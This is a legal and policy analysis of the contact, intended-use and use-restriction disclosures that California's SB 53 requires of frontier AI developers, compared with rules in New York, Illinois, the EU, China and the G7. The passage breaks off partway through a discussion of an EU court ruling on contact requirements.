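# What Frontier AI Developers Must Publish About Contact, Intended Uses and Restrictions

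## The three disclosures and California's duty to publish them

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the companies that build the largest AI models to publish a short transparency report with each new model. This section covers three of the seven required entries: a way for a person to reach the company, the uses the company intends for the model, and its general restrictions on use. The other four are simpler facts: the website address, release date, languages and kinds of output.

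The duty comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model is general-purpose if its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it for general output, and if people can adapt it to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples of this type. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish the seven entries, but the Act penalises only large ones for leaving them out.

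A contact channel is a way to reach the developer, such as an email address or a web form. An intended-use statement says what a model is for, such as "built for coding and research." A use restriction is a rule such as "no use in weapons development," and developers usually collect these rules in a usage policy. Most leading developers also publish a system card or model card with each model, a long document about the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. California lets this document serve as the transparency report.

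### From model cards to a statute

All three disclosures are older than frontier models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record called a model card. The group, most of whom worked at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They worried that people were using models in hiring, medicine and policing with almost no information about where those models fail. The first block of their card gives the developer's name, the licence and an address for questions. The second, "Intended Use", has prompts for the primary intended uses, the primary intended users and the out-of-scope uses. They based the last prompt on warning labels on food and toys, and gave specific examples, such as not using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

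Such precision was easy because the models were narrow. The paper's two sample cards described a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they liked, which does little harm with models like these. But for a model that writes software, drafts contracts and discusses chemistry, a developer could define the uses so broadly that the entry is uninformative. The template has hardly changed since. The version in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the same three headings for intended use and mostly adds prompts for more detail, such as real-world examples and the level of expertise expected of users.

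Governments took up the subject later. In July 2023, seven AI companies made a voluntary, unenforceable promise to the White House to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

California's first attempt at binding rules went much further than disclosure. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models above the same 10^26 computing threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, reprints much of the veto message. Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied stringent standards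 to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting or used it with sensitive data. Despite this objection, the Legislature kept the computing threshold in SB 53 rather than organising the bill around uses, and only two of the seven entries in the transparency report directly concern the use of a model.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of academics to propose a better approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), their final report, argued for a policy of "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should have them disclose what they know and make sure that others can check it. The report identified five areas where the public knew too little: how developers acquire data, their safety practices, their security practices, their testing before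 release, and the effects of their models once in use. Contact channels, intended uses and use restrictions are not among them. The group chose areas of "systemic opacity" based on a 2024 index in which 14 developers averaged 15% for openness about downstream impact and 32% for openness about data sources. Presumably the group did not consider contact details or usage policies a serious gap by comparison.

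Senator Scott Wiener quickly took up the recommendations. A July 2025 press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments that turned the SB 53 bill into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies. More changes followed under pressure from opponents. For the bill's September hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen ways it had been narrowed. Its drafters had dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They had also split developers into two tiers and given the lower tier a lighter transparency report, which is the list of seven entries. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect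 on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

The committee defended transparency reports with a comparison to the tobacco industry, which hid its own research on smoking and cancer. The comparison is a good argument for making large developers summarise their risk assessments, which the Act also requires, but it has little to do with a list of supported languages. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the law, likewise describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. The seven entries contribute little such evidence. They make more sense as a minimum requirement that a developer with modest revenue can meet in an afternoon.

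These disclosure requirements are also fairly likely to survive a court challenge. Forcing a company to publish something can raise a free-speech problem under the US Constitution. Bommasani and colleagues noted that judges are more likely to uphold such a mandate when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is light. A release date easily passes that test. An intended-use statement is slightly more open to challenge because it describes a purpose, though the purpose is the developer's own.

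### The seven entries

Section 22757.12(c) of California's Business and Professions Code lists the disclosures. The table pairs each one with the closest item in the 2019 model card.

| Required entry | Nearest prompt in the model card | What the developer gets to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | Name of the developing organisation | Very little |
| A mechanism that lets a natural person communicate with the developer | Where to send questions or comments | The kind of channel, who reads the messages, whether anyone replies |
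| The model's release date | Model date | Which date counts when access widens in stages |
| The languages the model supports | None | Whether "supports" means tested or merely usable |
| The modalities of output it supports | None | How finely to divide them |
| The model's intended uses | Primary intended uses | How broad the statement is and how much it explains |
| Any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | Licence; in part, out-of-scope uses | Which rules count as general, and whether a summary will do |

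The developer has to publish the report on the same website that the report lists, so the website entry mainly helps people who receive the report some other way, for example as a file that a downstream developer (a company building a product on someone else's model) passes to its customers.

In the contact entry, "natural person" is the legal term for a human being, not a company, so a sales desk that deals only with businesses would probably fall short. The wording does not expressly require an answer or set a deadline for one. It also leaves open whether a developer may require people to create an account first or let an automated assistant take the message.

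The modality entry covers only output, so the developer of a model that accepts video and speech but replies in writing needs to list only text. Readers will have to look elsewhere for the types of input the model accepts, which may matter more for privacy.

The Legislature adopted the model card's prompt for intended uses but not its prompts for intended users and unsuitable uses, so a developer need not name either. The restrictions entry covers some unsuitable uses, since a usage policy will often forbid the uses that worry the developer most. But a developer can permit a use that its model handles badly. It might allow the model to translate medical leaflets into Welsh while knowing that it does so poorly, and neither entry would clearly require the developer to disclose that.

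The last entry covers "generally applicable" restrictions, which include rules that bind everyone who uses the model and appear to exclude terms negotiated with a single customer. It is less clear whether they include rules for a class of users, such as businesses or free accounts. The entry also begins with "any", so a developer that imposes no general restrictions has none to publish. It is unclear whether the developer should say that it has none, though readers would find that useful.

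The California Legislature defined twelve terms in the Act, but none of the definitions answers these questions or covers the contact mechanism, intended uses or restrictions. The Act also doesn't direct any agency to define them. It "encourages" disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but makes this explicitly optional. In effect, developers will decide what the three disclosures mean by what they choose to publish, at least until someone takes a developer to court.

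Large frontier developers must also summarise in the same report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow their safety framework. This framework is the developer's published set of rules for assessing and managing such risks. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of the listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

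### Timing, place and form

The duty begins when a developer deploys a model. The California Legislature defines deploying as giving an outside party access to a frontier model so that the party can use, change or copy it or build it into other software. Releasing a public chatbot, selling access to programmers and posting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download all count. Internal use does not, so a developer can run a powerful model inside the company for months before it must publish any of the seven entries. The definition also excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report when it gives an unfinished model to outside testers.

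A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Act does not define that phrase either. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so nothing in the Act makes them disclose how they decide.

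Because only a change in the model triggers the duty to publish, a developer that changes just the rules for using it owes no new transparency report. If a developer releases a model in January and rewrites its usage policy in March, the January report can keep displaying restrictions that no longer hold. The Legislature addressed this problem for safety frameworks by requiring a large developer to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, but it wrote no similar rule for the seven entries.

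Developers must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites. The Act does not define those words, whereas California's law on automatically renewing subscriptions refers to type size and contrasting colour. An ordinary reading would rule out a page that no menu links to and no search engine can find.

It is less clear how much the Act requires of a developer that relies on its system card. The Act deems a developer compliant if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document", and system cards can run to hundreds of pages. On a literal reading, a developer could put its contact address on page 180, because the provision deems it compliant with the whole paragraph, including the requirement to publish conspicuously. But the Legislature directed courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which suggests that the address must be easy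 to find, since a contact channel that hardly anyone can find does not serve transparency. The second reading seems better, though a developer could credibly defend the first. The report must also contain the restrictions, and a system card that only links to a usage policy on another page arguably contains none.

Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The drafters probably had risk assessments in mind. It is hard to imagine a contact channel being a trade secret, but an intended use could be one, for instance if a developer had tuned a model for a product that a customer has not yet announced.

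### Who can punish an omission or a falsehood

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. As the National Law Review points out, the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. Frontier developers below the revenue line must also publish the seven entries, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

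The rules on false statements are similarly uneven. California bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, and bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Neither ban covers statements about intended uses and restrictions unless they touch on catastrophic risk. So if a developer states that it did not build a model for medical advice while its sales staff pitch the model to hospitals, neither ban applies.

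The penalty section arguably covers a false list of intended uses. The report must contain "the intended uses of the frontier model", and a list of pretended uses doesn't meet that requirement, so a large developer that publishes one has not published a compliant document. But if every false entry were already a violation, the separate bans on particular falsehoods would be partly pointless, so a court could rule either way.

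California's general consumer law fills part of the gap. The Unfair Competition Law, in section 17200 of the same code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California courts have long allowed plaintiffs to treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. The Attorney General and local prosecutors can sue under it for an injunction and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Section 17500 prohibits untrue or misleading statements made to sell goods or services, which would cover the developer with the hospital customers. SB 53's closing provisions keep both laws available by making its duties cumulative with other laws and preserving existing remedies.

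Public prosecutors can probably sue a small developer under the Unfair Competition Law, even though SB 53 exempts it from penalties. The developer would argue that the Legislature chose that exemption on purpose and that prosecutors should not use another law to get around it. California courts have tended to reject that sort of defence unless the other statute permits the conduct or bars the lawsuit, and SB 53 does neither. Ordinary users would find it much harder to sue, because a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property through the violation, and a missing email address costs few people money.

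### Two cases

A developer with $200 million in annual revenue and no larger parent or sister companies would break the law if it trained a model above the threshold, offered it to the public and published a report with six of the seven entries, omitting the contact channel. The duty to publish binds every frontier developer, but the Attorney General can seek the $1 million penalty only against large ones. The remaining option is a suit by a public prosecutor under the Unfair Competition Law, where an injunction ordering the developer to add a contact address would matter more than any monetary penalty.

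The result depends heavily on the revenue of the developer's corporate group. If a company with $400 million in revenue had bought a controlling stake in the developer, their combined revenue in the previous calendar year would put the developer over the threshold, and the same omission could cost it up to $1 million. A late political bargain also raised the threshold. Under the $100 million threshold in the earlier version of SB 53, this developer would have counted as large.

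The law bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from retaliating against an employee in a safety role who reports a violation of the Act to the Attorney General. "Safety role" covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but the law would protect one of them who reported a missing contact channel.

In the second case, a large developer releases a model to only 40 chosen companies. The definition of "deploy" refers to "a third party" and doesn't require a minimum number of recipients or public access, so 40 paying customers who use the model in their business are enough. The developer must therefore publish a report on its public website, even though the public cannot use the model. The report can still help the public, because the customers may build the model into products that reach millions of people, who would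 otherwise have no way to learn who made it or how to complain.

But if the 40 companies are there mainly to test the model, the developer has not deployed it. In many early-access programmes, customers both get real work done and report faults. Under the Act, the answer depends on the "primary purpose", but the Act doesn't say how to determine it. A developer in doubt could publish the seven entries, which takes little work, but a large developer would also have to publish the risk summaries on the same day, and those take longer.

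Two other provisions could reduce what the report contains in this second case. If the developer negotiates terms with each customer separately, it may have no generally applicable restrictions to list. And if one of the customers is a federal agency, the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of the agency's contract with the developer, as it might if the contract has a secrecy clause.

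### Who owes a report today

People outside the companies can only estimate how many models are above 10^26 operations, because developers seldom publish how much computing a model used. The figure is not among the seven entries either, so readers cannot even confirm from a transparency report that the model it covers is a frontier model. The law also complicates the sum by requiring developers to add the computing they spend on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run.

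Still, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the company behind the Grok models are very probably large frontier developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computing as those in 2023. At that rate, a successor to any 2023 model trained with more than 10^24 operations would now be over the Act's threshold, and the best models of 2023 were well above that figure. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent are harder to classify. Bommasani and colleagues counted models from all three as frontier models in March 2025, but they were judging ability, and some Chinese developers have reached high ability with comparatively little computing. The Act's text does not exempt companies for being abroad, since it does not limit frontier developers to those based in California.

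Downstream developers mostly have nothing to publish, because whether a person counts as a frontier developer depends on the computing power that person has used or intends to use. A start-up that downloads a very large model and adapts it with a little extra training has not itself used 10^26 operations. The original developer must publish the report, and the start-up's customers may never see it.

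The group will probably grow. In its guide *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects more models to cross the threshold as computing improves and investment continues. To keep the definitions current, the California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Among other things, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer meets the definition, which they mostly cannot do now. The department can only recommend changes, and making them takes a new law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the decision about which companies to include as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

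AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would amend SB 53. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the bill. Most of it concerns incident reports, state-assigned evaluators and emergency powers, but two changes of scope would affect the transparency report. The bill would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, replacing the revenue test. According to *RTFB*, a commentary by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), it would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure.

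If the seven entries and the rest of the penalty rule stayed the same, the lower threshold would cover developers that now have no obligations. The spending test would expose some smaller developers to fines for the first time. The developer with $200 million in revenue and no contact channel could well be among them, since a company training models of that size may easily spend half its revenue on research. The office's summary mentions no change to the entries and no definition of the three disclosures.

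Congress could override these requirements. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a bipartisan discussion draft, not yet introduced, that would block state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. SB 53 yields to federal law by its own terms. It is debatable whether a duty to publish an email address and a list of intended uses regulates "development", since the duty arises only on release.

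## How other rules ask for the same information

New York and Illinois have copied California's seven entries almost word for word, so one transparency report should satisfy all three states. The European Union and China ask for much of the same information, but for different readers. EU law requires developers to describe a model's uses and restrictions to regulators and business customers, and mostly lets developers decide whether to publish any of it. China requires companies to tell the public who a service is for and how to complain about it. The G7 countries also ask for public reports, but only as a voluntary commitment.

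Comparisons of frontier AI laws can miss these disclosures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules and found four duties in all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. Contact channels, intended uses and use restrictions are not on that list. One reason is that CSIS looked only at the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, and the code covers these items mainly in its transparency chapter.

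### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own bill. That version had no list of seven entries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but negotiated a replacement with lawmakers and signed that on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Section 1421(3)(a) of the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same seven entries as California's law, in the same order.

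Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Section 10(c)(1) of the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same list as New York's law, except that it uses "website" instead of "internet website". Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

The similarity is probably deliberate. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the three state laws look coordinated, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that New York had harmonised with existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. Congress may also borrow from the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier-model provisions of a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely track them.

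The two states copied the wording, so they also leave the contact mechanism, intended uses and restrictions undefined. Both accept a system card in place of a separate report. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, paraphrases the contact entry as a mechanism for "individuals", which is consistent with the reading that a sales desk for businesses would not be enough.

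New York and Illinois, like California, require every frontier developer to publish the entries, but only large developers face the statutory fines, and only the attorney general can sue for them. In New York and Illinois, the fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The RAISE Act preserves existing remedies, so New York's attorney general may also be able to sue smaller developers under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers repeated illegal acts in business. A small developer that released several models without a contact channel might face such a suit.

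New York is the most likely place for the missing definitions to appear. Its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further publication requirements. No California agency has that power over the seven entries. If the New York office decided that a contact mechanism must reach a person, developers would probably apply the rule everywhere, since few would want to maintain a separate report for each state.

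In Illinois, independent auditors will have to decide whether a one-line intended-use statement meets the law, and they may be the first to do so. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with all of section 10, including the seven entries. The auditor will surely spend most of its time on catastrophic risk. It must describe any material deviation, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. No other US jurisdiction requires such an audit.

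Illinois also has a provision that might let developers omit the seven entries. Its emergency management agency must designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's. To qualify, a federal rule must match Illinois on incident reporting and audits, but it need not require a transparency report. A developer that follows a designated rule counts as complying with "this Act", so it could argue that it no longer has to publish the seven entries. But it counts as complying only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, which suggests that a federal rule replaces only the duties it covers. New York avoids the problem by limiting its substitution clause to incident reports.

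Both states also collect contact details that the public will not see. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with their office addresses, their major owners, and the names and contact information of a first, second and third contact. The first contact is responsible for inquiries from the state office and other government bodies. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the information materially changes. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

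New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The unit was still hiring. State officials will therefore have three people to call at each large developer. New York residents get whatever mechanism the developer chooses, and neither state makes anyone at the company responsible for answering them.

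New York and Illinois must each set up a way for members of the public to tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Someone with a less serious complaint, such as that a model gives bad tax advice, still has to use the developer's own channel.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers far more developers. Its Article 53 applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at roughly 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of California's.

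Article 53 requires a developer to prepare two sets of documentation. One is for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and national authorities, who receive it on request. The other is for downstream developers. Annexes XI and XII of the Act list the minimum contents. Both sets must state the model's intended tasks, the kinds of AI system that can incorporate it, and the acceptable use policies that apply. The regulators' set also covers training methods, computing resources and energy use. The downstream developers' set has more practical detail, such as how the model works with outside software and how much input it can take at once.

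Neither annex asks for a contact channel, and Article 53 does not require developers to publish the information in either one. It requires every developer to publish only a summary of the content used for training. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the information in either annex unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. To use this exemption, they must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its usage. The EU does not require developers that sell access to their models to publish any information about use.

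Unlike California's law, Article 53 sets a standard of quality. The documentation for customers must give downstream developers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An intended-use statement that read "general text tasks" would probably satisfy California's law, but in the EU the developer would have trouble defending it to a customer building a recruitment tool who couldn't tell whether the model was suitable.

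Many leading developers show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the two sets and marks who is entitled to each item. Regulators and downstream developers both get the items on use. For the usage policy, a developer must link to it, attach a copy or state that none exists, which settles a point that California left open. The item on intended uses is looser. It lets the developer describe either the uses it intends, such as translation or programming help, or the uses it restricts. (The AI Act defines "intended purpose" for finished AI systems, but has no matching definition for models.)

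Under Measure 1.2 of the code, signatories publish contact details so that the AI Office and downstream developers can request the documentation. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what form these details should take. Signatories have 14 days to give a downstream developer the information. They must also keep the documentation up to date and save every old version for ten years. A regulator could then find out what a developer's documentation contained about permitted uses on a given date, even if the usage policy has changed since.

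Members of the public can read the published address, but they have no right to receive the documents if they write to it. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documents, in whole or in part. The code is also voluntary. A company that hasn't signed the transparency chapter must still provide the Article 53 documentation, but it has not promised to publish an address for requesting it. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter.

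The code's copyright chapter also requires a contact point for copyright holders. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, signatories must give them an easy way to complain and deal with complaints in a reasonable time. Signatories' usage policies must also prohibit uses that infringe copyright. None of the three US state laws specifies what a developer must restrict.

Developers based outside the EU, including most of the leading ones, must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before they release a model there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy of it, along with the developer's contact details, for ten years after release. Authorities can deal with the representative as well as the developer or instead of it. The representative must resign and inform the AI Office if it has reason to think the developer is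 breaking its obligations. This role is much more demanding than that of the contacts in New York and Illinois, who have to receive inquiries but don't have to check anything.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines also cover incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information. A developer could therefore be fined for giving the AI Office a false list of intended uses, but the office has to request the list before it can find it false. In California, it is debatable whether the penalty covers a false list.

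### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. The measures apply regardless of who built the underlying model and have no computing threshold, so a start-up that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has to make its own disclosures, while California would usually not require any from it.

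Article 10 requires a provider to disclose which groups of people, situations and uses its service is for. This includes the intended users, which the 2019 model card also covers but California's legislature left out. A Chinese technical standard adds that the provider should put this information somewhere prominent, such as the website's home page, or in the technical documentation if customers connect through a programming interface.

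Article 15 covers contact in more detail than any of the Western rules. A provider must set up a convenient portal for complaints and reports, publish its procedure and its time limit for responding, handle complaints promptly and tell people the outcome. The Measures do not set the time limit, so a provider could choose a long one. Users can still tell when a reply is late by checking the published limit, which users of a Californian contact form do not have.

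The Measures do not separately require providers to publish use restrictions. Article 9 requires providers to have a service agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and obligations. Many of the important prohibitions, including broad bans on political content, come from state law. If a provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activity, it must respond, for example by warning the user or suspending the account.

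Chinese regulators can impose the penalties in the country's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws do not apply, regulators can issue warnings or public criticism, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. For a popular chatbot, suspension could easily cost more than California's maximum fine. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, so officials may examine a service closely before many people have used it.

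### Voluntary promises

The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, published in October 2023, asks companies to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". It calls for a transparency report with every significant new release, an idea California put into law nearly two years later. The seven companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023 had already accepted almost identical wording.

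This request is broader than California's on uses, because a report on inappropriate domains should include uses that a developer permits but its model handles badly.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the G7 code in February 2025. The framework is a questionnaire for companies, and one question is whether they publish clear reports on appropriate and inappropriate uses. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers but does not vouch for their accuracy. A company can describe its reporting practice in general terms without showing that it followed the practice for a particular model.

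The evidence about the White House promises is better. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

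The scores need careful reading, because a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it also gets zero. This is much less of a problem for the promise to report on appropriate uses, which a company can keep only by publishing. But the overall scores cover eight commitments, so they cannot show how well companies kept that one. They do suggest that companies differ widely in what they publish when nobody can penalise them, which is a fair argument for putting even simple disclosures into law.

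### What changes with the reader

A regulator can receive things that a developer would never publish, such as the names of staff or details of how it trained a model. The regulator can also demand more detail when an answer is vague. But a file kept for a regulator may go unread for years, and nobody else can find the mistakes in it. Journalists, competitors and claimants' lawyers can compare a public list of intended uses with the developer's advertising.

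Customers, by contrast, need detail to decide whether to build on the model. A company that wants to make a tool for summarising patient records needs to know whether the usage policy allows this and whether the developer thinks the model is capable of it. Large customers can address such questions in the contract, and US federal agencies ask for some of this information when they buy AI. Small customers mostly have to accept what the developer provides.

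The information customers receive can be very limited. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a model card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21% of the cards referred to a usage policy. Alibaba had published a usage policy for its Qwen models but did not mention it in the model cards or the licences, so a customer could read everything that came with the download without learning that the policy existed.

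Popular models did not have fuller documentation either. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a model's card contained. Counting terms is a crude measure, and most of these models are probably well below the frontier threshold. Downloading a model also differs from signing a contract with its developer, so paying customers of the largest developers may get fuller documentation. Still, Chae and colleagues give some reason to doubt that demand alone will ensure that people who build on a model are told about its restrictions, which makes the EU's 14-day rule look more useful.

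The public usually needs less detail, in plain language. Many people don't know which model a product uses, so they won't look for the transparency report. A downstream developer in California or the EU has no general duty under these rules to pass it on. The patient whose records the tool summarises can't request the EU documentation either, so their protection against a wrong summary depends mainly on whether the company selling the tool has read it.

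The right contact channel also depends on who is writing. A regulator wants a named person with authority, a customer wants someone who can send documents, and a member of the public wants someone who will act on a complaint. One email address can technically serve all three, but the EU code sets a 14-day deadline only for responding to customers, and the US state laws set no deadline for responding to anyone who writes to the published address.

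| Regime | Contact | Intended uses | Restrictions | Audience | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A mechanism for a natural person | Yes | Any that apply generally | Public | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus three contacts filed with the state | Yes | As in California | Public; state only for the filed contacts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
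| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York | Yes | As in California | As in New York; auditors from 2028 | As in New York |
| EU, AI Act Articles 53 and 54 | Authorised representative for non-EU developers | Intended tasks and suitable kinds of AI system | Acceptable use policies | Regulators on request; downstream developers | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, Code of Practice transparency chapter | Published details for requesting documentation | Intended or restricted uses | Usage policy, or a statement that none exists | Regulators and downstream developers; public optional | None of its own; AI Act fines still apply |
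| China, Interim Measures | Complaint portal with a published procedure and response time | Intended users, situations and uses | No separate publication duty; service agreement with users | Public | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service; penalties under other laws |
| G7 code and OECD framework | No general channel; encourages ways to report faults | Domains of appropriate use | Domains of inappropriate use | Public | None |

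## What counts as a way to reach the developer

California requires "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". This leaves a lot open, but "enables" suggests that the channel has to work. "Communicate with" suggests an exchange, since the law could have said "send messages to" if one-way contact were enough. "Natural person" covers anyone, whereas many consumer laws protect only a company's users or customers.

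The phrase doesn't require the developer to answer, and lawmakers probably left that out on purpose. Elsewhere in the Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, they required large frontier developers to accept anonymous reports from safety staff and to send each reporter a monthly update on the investigation, but they wrote no similar requirement for the public. The most natural reading is that an ordinary person's message must be able to reach someone at the company who could reply, and that the company may decide whether to reply.

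### Channels that look similar

A large developer probably runs several channels that accept messages, and most of them would not satisfy the contact entry by themselves.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it is for | What the sender can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's contact mechanism | Any natural person | Anything | No express right to a reply |
| Contact point for authorities | Officials | Inquiries and legal requests | Depends on the official's powers |
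| Security-flaw address | Mainly security researchers | Flaws that the developer's policy accepts | Whatever the policy promises |
| Complaints procedure, as in China and India | Users; in India, victims too | Problems with the service | An outcome, with a time limit |
| California's incident portal | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | No express right to a reply |
| Internal whistleblower channel | Safety staff | Catastrophic danger or breaches of the Act | Monthly updates |

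The address for reporting security flaws is the easiest to confuse with a general contact, because it is often public and well staffed. But a developer that listed only this address would send most people to a team whose published rules exclude their problem.

The state's incident portal is also a poor substitute. It covers only critical safety incidents, and the form must include fields for why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, which an outsider could hardly know. The Act requires California's Office of Emergency Services, which runs the portal, to review reports from developers, but only permits it to review reports from the public.

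### Laws that define good contact

European courts have been interpreting a similar requirement since 2008. The EU's e-commerce directive requires online businesses to publish details, including an email address, that let people contact them rapidly and communicate with them in a "direct and effective manner". The leading ruling is the European Court of Justice's *Bundesverband v Deutsche Internet Versicherung* (2008), case C-298/07. A German consumer federation had sued a car insurer that sold policies only online and gave out its phone number only after a sale. Before buying, people could email the insurer or fill in a web form.

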